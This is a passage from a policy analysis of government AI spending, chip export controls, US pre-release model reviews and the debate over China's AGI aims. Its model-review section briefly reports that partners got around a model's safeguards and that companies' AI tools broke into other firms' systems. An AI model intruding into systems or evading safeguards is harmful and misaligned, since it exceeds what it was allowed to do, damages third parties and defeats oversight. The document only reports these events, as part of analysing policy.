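Congress did not agree. The House bill gave the new AI office no money and increased the Office of Science's budget instead. A Senate draft from November allows up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). For now, the department is working at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026.

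The department has awarded smaller sums. FedScoop reported in April 2026 that the department had announced $320 million of investments in December 2025 and then opened a call for projects worth more than $293 million. In October it awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). These three figures can't safely be added together, because the October awards may come from the $293 million call.

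The October projects have specific scientific uses. One team will build a computer simulation of a fusion machine so engineers can improve how it runs. Others will map underground reservoirs for geothermal power, look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. These are deployment goals, though some of the teams will also build general tools. Genesis looks like an enabling programme in the request and a deployment programme in the awards, so a coder should label each stage separately.

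Officials also cite much larger totals. Wilkinson reports that around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and that companies have committed $2.5 billion, including computing power and access to models. Companies can value the computing they donate at list price, even if it costs them much less to provide. Some of the agencies' money may be existing research funding under a new name. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that the programme's director, Darío Gil, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

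The Pentagon's requests are about a hundred times larger. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, officials ask for $102.5 billion for autonomy and AI:

| Item | Request | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | 52.3% | Deployment |
| Government-owned AI computing | $46.0 billion | 44.9% | Enabling |
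| "AI-Enabled Deterrence" | $2.4 billion | 2.3% | Unknown, as the details are classified |
| AI in cyber operations, intelligence, manufacturing and maintenance | $0.5 billion | 0.5% | Deployment |

The drone figure overstates spending on AI because it includes $13.5 billion for leased sites, containers and other logistics, and $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones. Part of the computing money would support a "strategic training core", which the Pentagon could use to train its own large models. Officials don't say how capable those models should be, so the item stays in the enabling group, but it is probably the closest thing the federal government has to a budget line for frontier models.

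Congress has not approved any of this money. The $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion defence package that the White House wants Congress to pass separately from the ordinary budget, by a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November it was unclear whether enough Republicans supported the package (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee as saying that the package is "not going to happen". It also reports a Senate plan to move nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, with drones among the priorities. Some of the drone money may therefore survive, but the $46 billion for computing looks much less secure.

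Requested funding is also far larger than existing funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in the previous budget. A researcher who counted requests would conclude that drones dominate American public spending on AI, even though this group was barely noticeable in the previous year's budget.

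The research programmes are small by comparison. NSF supports a national pilot that gives academics access to computing power and data, and is offering up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with AI. Both are mainly enabling programmes. The House Science Committee reports that NIST also manages $7.4 billion for semiconductor research.

### China: funds, banks and vouchers

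China's largest identifiable fund is for chips, an enabling goal. The third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which Chinese investors call the Big Fund, began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, and six state banks promised about a third of the capital. Registered capital is what shareholders have committed to pay in over several years, so it is closer to approved money than to spending.

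In January 2025 the state also set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. Nearly all of this money came from the third Big Fund, so adding the two funds together would count it twice. The AI fund can buy shares both in companies that make models and in companies that apply them, so a coder would need a list of its investments, not just its name, to classify it.

Neither AI Plus nor the current five-year plan has its own budget. Ministries and local governments pay for AI Plus pilots out of their ordinary budgets, often together with the firms that take part. The lack of a central total is therefore weak evidence about how much China spends on deployment.

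City governments publish better figures in some cases. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan of vouchers for AI companies and their customers, in three parts:

- 600 million yuan for renting computing power (enabling)
- 300 million yuan for using AI models (deployment)
- 100 million yuan for buying training data (enabling)

By this count, 30% of the Shanghai money is for deployment. The true share could be higher, because companies decide how to use the computing that the city subsidises with vouchers, and could use it to run a customer service system, for example.

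State bank finance is the hardest public money to measure. Bank of China said in January 2025 that it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies across the AI industry, nearly three times the capital of the third Big Fund. But companies will have to repay most of it, and a commercial bank might have made some of the same loans without any government policy. The public cost is only the difference between the bank's terms and what a private lender would have charged, plus any losses, and nobody publishes that figure.

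In mid-2025, analysts at Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with about 400 billion coming from the government. If they were right, the state provided more than half, a much larger share than in the United States. The estimate is only a rough guide because it relies on assumptions about spending by local governments and state companies, which is the hardest to trace.

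### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In February 2025, the European Commission said its InvestAI programme would mobilise €200 billion, most of which is supposed to come from private investors. The programme includes €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Under rules that EU governments adopted in early 2026, the EU budget can pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's computing costs, and the host countries have to contribute at least as much. Companies would therefore pay up to two-thirds, and will have a large say in what the computers are used for.

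The smaller AI factories have firmer funding. The EU and its member states planned to spend €10 billion on them and the supercomputers they use between 2021 and 2027. The Commission has set aside about €1 billion from existing research and digital technology programmes for the Apply AI Strategy.

The Commission has announced €30 billion for computing and €1 billion for getting people to use AI, although its strategies give adoption much more attention than that ratio suggests. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a gigafactory costs billions and helping a hospital choose software costs far less. National governments also pay for adoption through their own health, education and industrial budgets. Even so, the Commission has committed most of this money to enabling goals, and of the projects it funds, the gigafactories could most easily become a frontier programme.

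Britain has a similar balance on a smaller scale. In July 2025 the government said it would invest up to £2 billion in public computing by 2030. This includes more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold and up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies and supports their research, can spend up to £500 million.

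The Unit is the closest thing to a capability programme in the British budget, but whether it counts as one depends on what it buys. A stake in a company that designs new medicines with AI would be deployment funding, while a stake in a company that trains general-purpose models could be capability funding. If the government spent both sums in full, the Unit would account for a fifth of the combined £2.5 billion. For comparison, Microsoft alone said in September 2025 that it would invest about £22 billion in Britain by 2028, mostly in data centres and their running costs. British ministers often present such pledges as a success of their AI plan, but the money is private.

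### The Gulf states: investor and government at once

Abu Dhabi has one of the clearest deployment budgets of the six cases. Its government set aside 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for the digital strategy that contains its automation targets. Some of the money will pay for cloud computing and ordinary software, but the uses are specific.

The larger sums go through state-backed investors. In 2024 Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX, an investment firm that aims to manage $100 billion. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme in the United States. In Saudi Arabia the Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which builds data centres, invests in foreign companies and offers Arabic-language models.

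A purchase of OpenAI shares could be a capability programme, since the money helps to build frontier models, or an ordinary investment by a fund that expects the shares to rise in value. Knowing who is in charge doesn't settle which it is. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX, and Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain.

The terms of a deal are better evidence of a government's aim than the amount. A financial investor wants a good price and perhaps a seat on the board. A government with a policy aim may also want data centres on its own territory, access to chips or training for its engineers. Abu Dhabi has got some of these. G42 is building a data centre campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI will use one gigawatt of it. That points to an enabling goal, but it doesn't show that the UAE wants to develop the world's best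 models itself, because OpenAI trains the models and decides who can use them.

Home-grown Gulf models are a small part of the total. The best known are Falcon, from an Abu Dhabi government research institute, and ALLaM, which Humain took over from the Saudi data authority. Neither government publishes a separate budget for its models.

### The largest programmes together

| Case | Programme | Amount | Stage | Type |
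|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Military drones | $53.6 billion | Requested | Deployment |
| United States | Military AI computing | $46.0 billion | Requested | Enabling |
| United States | Genesis Mission office | $1.2 billion | Requested; both chambers refused | Enabling |
| United States | Genesis projects, October 2026 | $159 million | Awarded | Deployment |
| China | Third Big Fund | 344 billion yuan | Approved | Enabling |
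| China | National AI fund | 60 billion yuan, nearly all from the Big Fund | Approved | Unclear |
| EU | AI gigafactories | €20 billion, including private money | Announced | Enabling |
| EU | AI factories and supercomputers | €10 billion, 2021–2027 | Approved | Enabling |
| EU | Apply AI | About €1 billion | Approved | Deployment |
| United Kingdom | Public computing | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | Approved | Enabling |
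| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Approved | Capability, weakly |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore | Approved; ₹19 crore spent in the first year | Mostly enabling |
| India | Semicon 2.0 | ₹127,000 crore | Approved | Enabling |
| UAE | Abu Dhabi digital strategy | 13 billion dirhams | Approved | Deployment |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | No total published | Unclear | Mostly enabling |

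Only one programme in the table has a capability label, and that label is weak. From the budgets alone, hardly any government would appear to be paying for the best models, including the American government, which says it must have them.

### What public budgets leave out

The main reason is that American companies pay to develop the most capable models themselves. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a total of $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. At that rate, they would spend the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget in about 17 hours. Total American spending on AI computing infrastructure could pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

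Only part of the $650 billion is capability spending, because the companies use their data centres both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, which is deployment. They don't publish the split, but even if only a fifth went to training and research on frontier models, that would be $130 billion, about 26 times what federal agencies have committed to Genesis. Washington's help for these companies, such as faster permits, doesn't appear as a budget line.

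China also has large private investors. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than the whole capital of the third Big Fund. Low spending doesn't prove low ambition, because budgets reflect what a country can afford. Brookings argues that American chip controls and smaller budgets have pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, and that some have come close to the best American models with far less computing power. Copying from American models may explain part of that result.

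Computing power creates the other large gap, because it accounts for most of the civilian money in the table and can serve either kind of goal. Chip counts and construction budgets don't show how the machines are used. If the operators of public supercomputers published the share of hours that went to training general-purpose models, to science and to public services, a coder could divide the money accordingly and settle many cases. The Indian figure of 85% shows how much such a record can change the classification.

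### Spending on safety research

Governments publish little about what they spend on making AI safe, and they count different things. Britain has the clearest figure and probably the largest specialist body. The government gave the AI Security Institute £100 million when it started as a task force in 2023, and its budget has since been about £66 million a year. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and funds outside research on controlling them. If the government spreads its £2 billion for public computing evenly over five years, it will spend £400 million a year on computing, about six times the institute's budget.

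In India the same comparison gives ₹20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI against ₹4,563 crore for computing, or about ₹1 for every ₹220. The Indian money also covers a different kind of work. The ministry lists eight projects, on subjects including reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining a model's decisions and auditing algorithms. These are useful for a government that wants to deploy AI in hospitals and welfare offices. None of them is mainly about whether a very capable model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developers' control.

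The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. In March 2024 Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. CAISI tests models for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, but the commerce secretary has also told it to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Its small budget is therefore not all for safety. The White House attached no money to the AI Action Plan's call for research on understanding and controlling models.

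In the EU, much of the spending goes to implementing the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office offered about €9 million in 2025 for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, including chemical and biological risks. The EU's research programme also gives universities safety grants, but these are hard to separate from other computer science grants. China launched a network of research institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025. It has no published budget, and its members fund much of the work themselves. The UAE and Saudi Arabia publish no comparable figure.

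These sums don't follow the type of goal in any obvious way. Britain wants to be a maker of AI and has a weak capability goal, yet it spends the most on a specialist safety institute. India spends almost nothing on capability and puts 0.2% of its mission's budget into safety. The history of the two programmes explains the difference at least as well as their goals do. Britain set up its institute around the safety summit of November 2023, when its ministers wanted to lead on AI safety. India's cabinet approved its mission four months later to give the country's researchers and start-ups the chips they lacked.

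## Rules, export controls and what was carried out

Some of the most important government decisions about AI barely appear in a budget. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. The decision cost the department almost nothing, but Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion. Permits, procurement rules and reviews of new models also cost governments little. Because officials who impose a rule usually anger someone, these measures are often better evidence of a government's aims than the wording of its strategy.

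Officials write a rule's stated purpose partly for courts, allies and the press, so what triggers the rule and who is exempt are also useful to check. If exporters need a licence because a chip is powerful and the buyer is headquartered in a rival country, the government is worried about that rival's capability. Requiring agencies to use AI serves a deployment goal, and speeding up permits for data centres serves an enabling goal.

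In the US AI Action Plan, the White House recommended giving frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit from them. A later presidential memorandum directed agencies to speed up access to advanced models, according to the Wilson Center. An executive order on permits opened federal land to data centres and let large projects use FAST-41, a process that coordinates approvals from different agencies.

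### Chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, introduced the main controls in October 2022. Companies needed a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them, and BIS would normally refuse. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that fell just outside the limits, so BIS redrew the limits a year later. BIS said both rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage".

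In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. In its summary of the rule, BIS said it aimed to impair some countries' capability to produce advanced chips. This is unusually direct evidence of a goal to keep a rival behind.

The policy then loosened under Trump. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into licensing tiers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts that after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. That summer Nvidia got permission to resume selling the H20 in China. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese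 customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, and BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026.

These sales suggest that Washington wants more than to hold China back. Officials who favoured them argued that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would buy less from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The American export targets rest on the same reasoning. The White House's AI Action Plan includes both aims, holding China back and keeping foreign developers on American technology, and chip policy has swung between them.

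On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. Chinese firms use data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models, according to the Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. The rule came after the Wilson Center wrote in August 2026 that the administration had made no major revisions to the Biden-era controls. That assessment was already debatable after the H200 decision and is now out of date.

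The main provisions took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States.
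- Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

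A company with 760 H100s could not train a model to rival the world's best in a reasonable time, but it could run a popular chatbot. The rule may therefore limit how Chinese companies serve customers abroad as well as how they train models. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term purpose of the controls as limiting the computing power Chinese companies have to "develop and deploy" frontier models. A chip control is good evidence that a government worries about a rival's capability, but it also holds back the rival's deployment.

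The exemption for American companies lets an American cloud provider keep building in Malaysia with less paperwork than a Malaysian provider, so the rule also supports the goal of having the world run on American systems.

The rule is weaker evidence of a settled policy, because several other motives could explain its timing. Reuters links it to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and notes that Trump often takes action on technology before meetings with Beijing. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of tough scrutiny from Congress. The administration was also divided over overseas chip sales (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). BIS's press release (2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which may mean that BIS did not fully support it. China condemned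 the rule as "economic coercion" (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026).

### Reviewing American models before release

In 2026 the administration also began to restrict American models. Under the White House order of 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified hacking test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico.

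*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) and other news reports described this as a review before wider release. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Public release could come later still. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, which, as Just Security points out, officials could not lawfully have introduced unless an existing or new law allowed it.

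Trump also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government therefore wants defenders to use models that it also considers dangerous enough to review.

Ten days after the order, BIS used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had launched the model three days earlier. The Wilson Center reports that the company's partners had found ways around its safeguards, and that the government temporarily limited access for non-Americans. 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that Anthropic had to take both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 offline. Both accounts could be right, since an AI company can't easily check every user's nationality.

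Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default. RANE warns that these restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

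The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration showed the details to the companies but not to the public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the framework still unpublished in mid-October. He writes that it is unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safety cooperation because allied testing bodies need access to the same models.

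Curi reports that by October the Commerce Department was managing the reviews and had used them for the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Critics dispute how voluntary the reviews are. Jessica Ji of CSET told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes the same view. The order supports the administration's account, but the Fable 5 episode is a strong reason to believe the critics. A company that has seen a rival lose access to its customers within days of a launch will probably accept a 30-day review.

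American companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt from the review, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). The exemption would be strange if safety were the only concern, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already copied. It makes more sense as part of the plan to get businesses around the world to build on American open models. The administration seems to have put the spread of these models ahead of caution.

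### A rule each from China, the EU and the United Kingdom

China has reviewed chatbots before release since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company that offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and has to file details of its algorithm. The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a carmaker can use a model on its production line without this review. Whether a service needs review depends on the size and nature of its audience, not on how capable the model is. This fits the government's aims of spreading AI throughout industry and keeping tight control of public speech.

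The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, or about a month on 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission uses computing power as a rough stand-in for capability, so this is a governance rule for frontier models. Most models above the threshold come from American and Chinese companies. Unlike the American review, the Act gives open models above the threshold no general exemption.

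Since 2024, Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required central government departments to publish a record of certain algorithmic tools, mainly those that deal directly with the public or strongly influence decisions about people. The standard applies regardless of a tool's capability, so even a simple scoring formula can count. Ministers clearly expected departments to use a lot of AI and wanted the public to be able to see it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January.

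| Rule | Trigger | Main exemption | Goal it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule, 2026 | Powerful chips used for Chinese companies, or sent to five countries | American companies in the five countries | Keeping a rival behind; exports |
| US model review, 2026 | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | Open-weight models | Governance; diffusion of open models |
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | Public services that could shape opinion | Use inside companies | Governance of speech; deployment in industry |
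| EU systemic-risk rule | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | Models still in research | Governance of frontier models |
| UK transparency standard | Departments' use of tools that affect the public | Some security uses | Deployment, with accountability |

### How much of the American plan was carried out

The British records show that a written rule can fail as easily as a strategy. The Wilson Center's audit of the AI Action Plan is the most detailed test of whether any of the six governments did what it promised. Its analysts split the plan into 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence of progress on each, up to 27 August 2026.

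| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Completed" means that an agency produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new programme, whether or not anything improved as a result. The status of the 33 recommendations in the last group is unclear because some defence and intelligence work is secret, so officials may have finished several of them or ignored them. The audit also counts every recommendation equally, whether it concerns a training portal or the national power grid.

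The government did best on tasks that one department could complete by publishing something. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models, and the federal purchasing agency has negotiated access to commercial AI for other agencies. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

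Infrastructure is further behind. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for a first round of data centres, and two projects entered the FAST-41 process. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres or new electricity supply that it could credit to the plan, and no measurable cut in waiting times. The federal energy regulator had ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users.

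The export programme had received 78 applications, but the Commerce Department hadn't publicly named any priority packages. There was also no public record of either of the two federal finance agencies involved committing to a selected package. Diplomacy moved faster, and 35 countries signed a statement at the Pax Silica summit in June.

Most of the lagging work serves enabling and deployment goals. The audit is a poor guide to whether the United States is reaching its capability goal, because private American companies build the models and could stay ahead for years even if federal agencies missed half of their recommendations.

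### Reviews of the other plans

The British government reviewed its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2026 and reported that it had met 38 of 50 commitments, or 76%. This figure can't be compared with the 7% in the American audit, because British officials assessed their own work and could meet some commitments by publishing a document. For example, the plan called for a long-term strategy for computing power, and the government published one in July 2025. The twentyfold expansion of public computing, by contrast, will take until 2030. The American figure would also be 59% if partly implemented recommendations counted as met.

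The European Commission also reported on the first year of its AI Continent Action Plan, but independent reviews cover only the earlier plans. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, reviewed the AI plans of 2018 and 2021. It found that the Commission and national governments had coordinated poorly, that investment targets were too vague, and that the Commission had no proper system for tracking the results of its AI investments. The newer strategies set more specific targets for computing power, but it is too early to know whether tracking has improved.

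China doesn't appear to have published any comparable review of AI Plus. The plan isn't a list of numbered commitments, so an outside auditor would first have to decide what to count. The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, in charge of coordination and told local governments to set examples and spread successful practices. Officials who follow that instruction will report far more successes than failures. Sheehan and the Jamestown Foundation have raised concerns that adoption is shallow, based on examples and expert opinion rather than a count.

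The planning agency usually assesses five-year plans halfway through and reports to the legislature. Its assessment of the current plan should come in 2028, shortly after the first AI Plus deadline.

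## The dispute over whether China is pursuing AGI

China's planning agency can report in 2028 how far AI has spread through the economy, but its figures won't show whether the country's leaders are also trying to build AGI. Analysts who work from the same Chinese documents disagree about this, which makes China the hardest country to classify by type of goal. Those who doubt that China is pursuing AGI take AI Plus at face value, as a deployment plan that needs decent models. If they are wrong, a researcher who relied on AI Plus to classify China's goals would miss one of the main ones.

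### Three readings of the same record

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, in The Wire China, calls the idea of an escalating race between the United States and China "powerful, yet misleading", and says that American companies are racing. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, relies mainly on the Communist Party Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. The headline of the official report on that session called for the country to be "Strongly Oriented Toward Applications" (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025).

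In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic and judged the Skeptic the winner. The newsletter found no central AGI project, no attempt to concentrate resources on one, and no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The sceptics' evidence overlaps, though. Rinehart, for example, quotes ChinaTalk's claim that most delegates at the 2024 session of China's legislature saw AGI as a distant goal.

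Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation), thinks the sceptics have considered only half of a single system. The state builds computing centres, funds research programmes and competitions, and sets standards for evaluating models, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. In his account, officials don't have to choose between AGI and diffusion, because applications bring growth and public support, and breakthroughs give the Party control over a technology it would otherwise have to import.

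Brookings takes a position between the two. It describes Chinese firms as racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, while still trying to build world-class models. Efficiency includes storing a model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory they take up by half or three-quarters. This describes the firms well, but it doesn't settle what the government wants. A laboratory that gets more out of each chip can use the spare computing power to serve more customers or to train a stronger model.

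Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides ask different questions. ChinaTalk looks for people who believe that AI will likely surpass humans at nearly all mental work within years, and who invest accordingly. Johnson argues that AGI is a top-priority project, which could be true even if no one expects it soon. A government could also aim for AGI without ranking it above deployment, or rank it highly without trying to reach it before the United States. The table compares what we would expect to find if AGI were a central aim of the state with what we would expect if deployment came first.

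| Evidence | AGI is a central aim | Deployment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| National documents | Officials name AGI, define it and attach tasks or dates | Officials leave it out, or mean general-purpose models such as chatbots |
| Local plans | Cities pay for research on general intelligence | Cities use the label to attract firms and applications |
| Companies | Officials push laboratories towards AGI | Founders talk about AGI and officials about applications |
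| Open models | Officials keep the strongest models at home | Officials encourage free release |
| Chips | The state concentrates its chips and buys the best available | Chips stay scattered, and self-sufficiency matters more than speed |

### What officials mean by *tongyong rengong zhineng*

Specialists at CSET, an American research centre, disagree about whether to translate this Chinese phrase as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". In a translator's note to Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, CSET advises that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, not one that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting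 "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They add that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI.

Both claims could be true of different writers. Yuan's article is an interview with Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing. His definition requires a system that can do an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values. That is much closer to AGI than to a chatbot, so the translator's general rule fits poorly with the interview it accompanies. By contrast, *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026), written in English for an international audience, defines "AGI" as a general-purpose system that can learn, reason and adapt across fields, without mentioning matching humans. The origin of the term is therefore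 a weak guide to what a committee meant by it, and a coder has to look at each use.

| Date | National source | Use of the term |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | A research topic: "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | Leaders should attach importance to developing it |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | None |
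| August 2025 | AI Plus | None |
| March 2026 | Government work report | None |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | The state will explore development paths towards it |

Johnson relies on the 2017 phrase to argue that AGI was a goal from the start. But "general" could describe the mathematical models, in which case the State Council wanted general models of AI, not models of general AI. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term, which is hard to reconcile with his quotation.

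The 2023 statement is better evidence, because the Politburo is the Party's core leadership and drafts its published sentences carefully. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that the state newspaper Economic Daily defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an article from a couple of months later in People's Daily, also a state newspaper, which contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described it as being in its early stages. The first definition could fit AGI, while the second fits a model that can do several jobs. Neither, as quoted, involves outperforming people. The meeting also took place a few months after ChatGPT came out, so the leaders may have been thinking of large language models.

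The sceptics make too much of the absence of "AGI" from the official report in April 2025. Helen Toner of CSET observed in a DigiChina forum that the report also left out generative AI, large language models and agents, although officials clearly knew about all three. The expert who briefed the leaders, Zheng Nanning, came from an older tradition of computer vision research. Because the report mentions hardly any recent technology, its omission of AGI is weak evidence. The call for an application-oriented approach is much stronger evidence for the sceptics, and Johnson doesn't discuss it. The line he quotes from Xi, "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", could refer to AI of any kind.

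Johnson also finds AGI in documents that don't use the term. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate general large models with industry-specific ones, and he concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But the ministry was distinguishing general-purpose models, such as chatbots, from models for particular industries, such as steelmaking. He also reads the AI Plus targets for smart devices and agents as a benchmark for "applied AGI", though officials could meet them partly with phones and fitness watches. In both cases he treats a deployment goal as a capability goal because better models would help to achieve it, and almost any AI plan could be classified that way.

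The current five-year plan is stronger evidence for his view than any document he had when he wrote. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's line on AGI the first explicit reference to it in a major national policy document. Trivium suggests that the plan uses the cautious verb "explore" because officials may doubt that training ever larger models is the only way to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. The annual work report does not mention AGI, and Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina collection, infers that leaders see it as worth several years of research but not urgent this year.

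Euclera's English translation may make the plan sound slightly more energetic than the Chinese original. It has China "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese sentence, reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no equivalent of "actively". The post describes AGI as the most important invention in history and criticizes the planners for giving it less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

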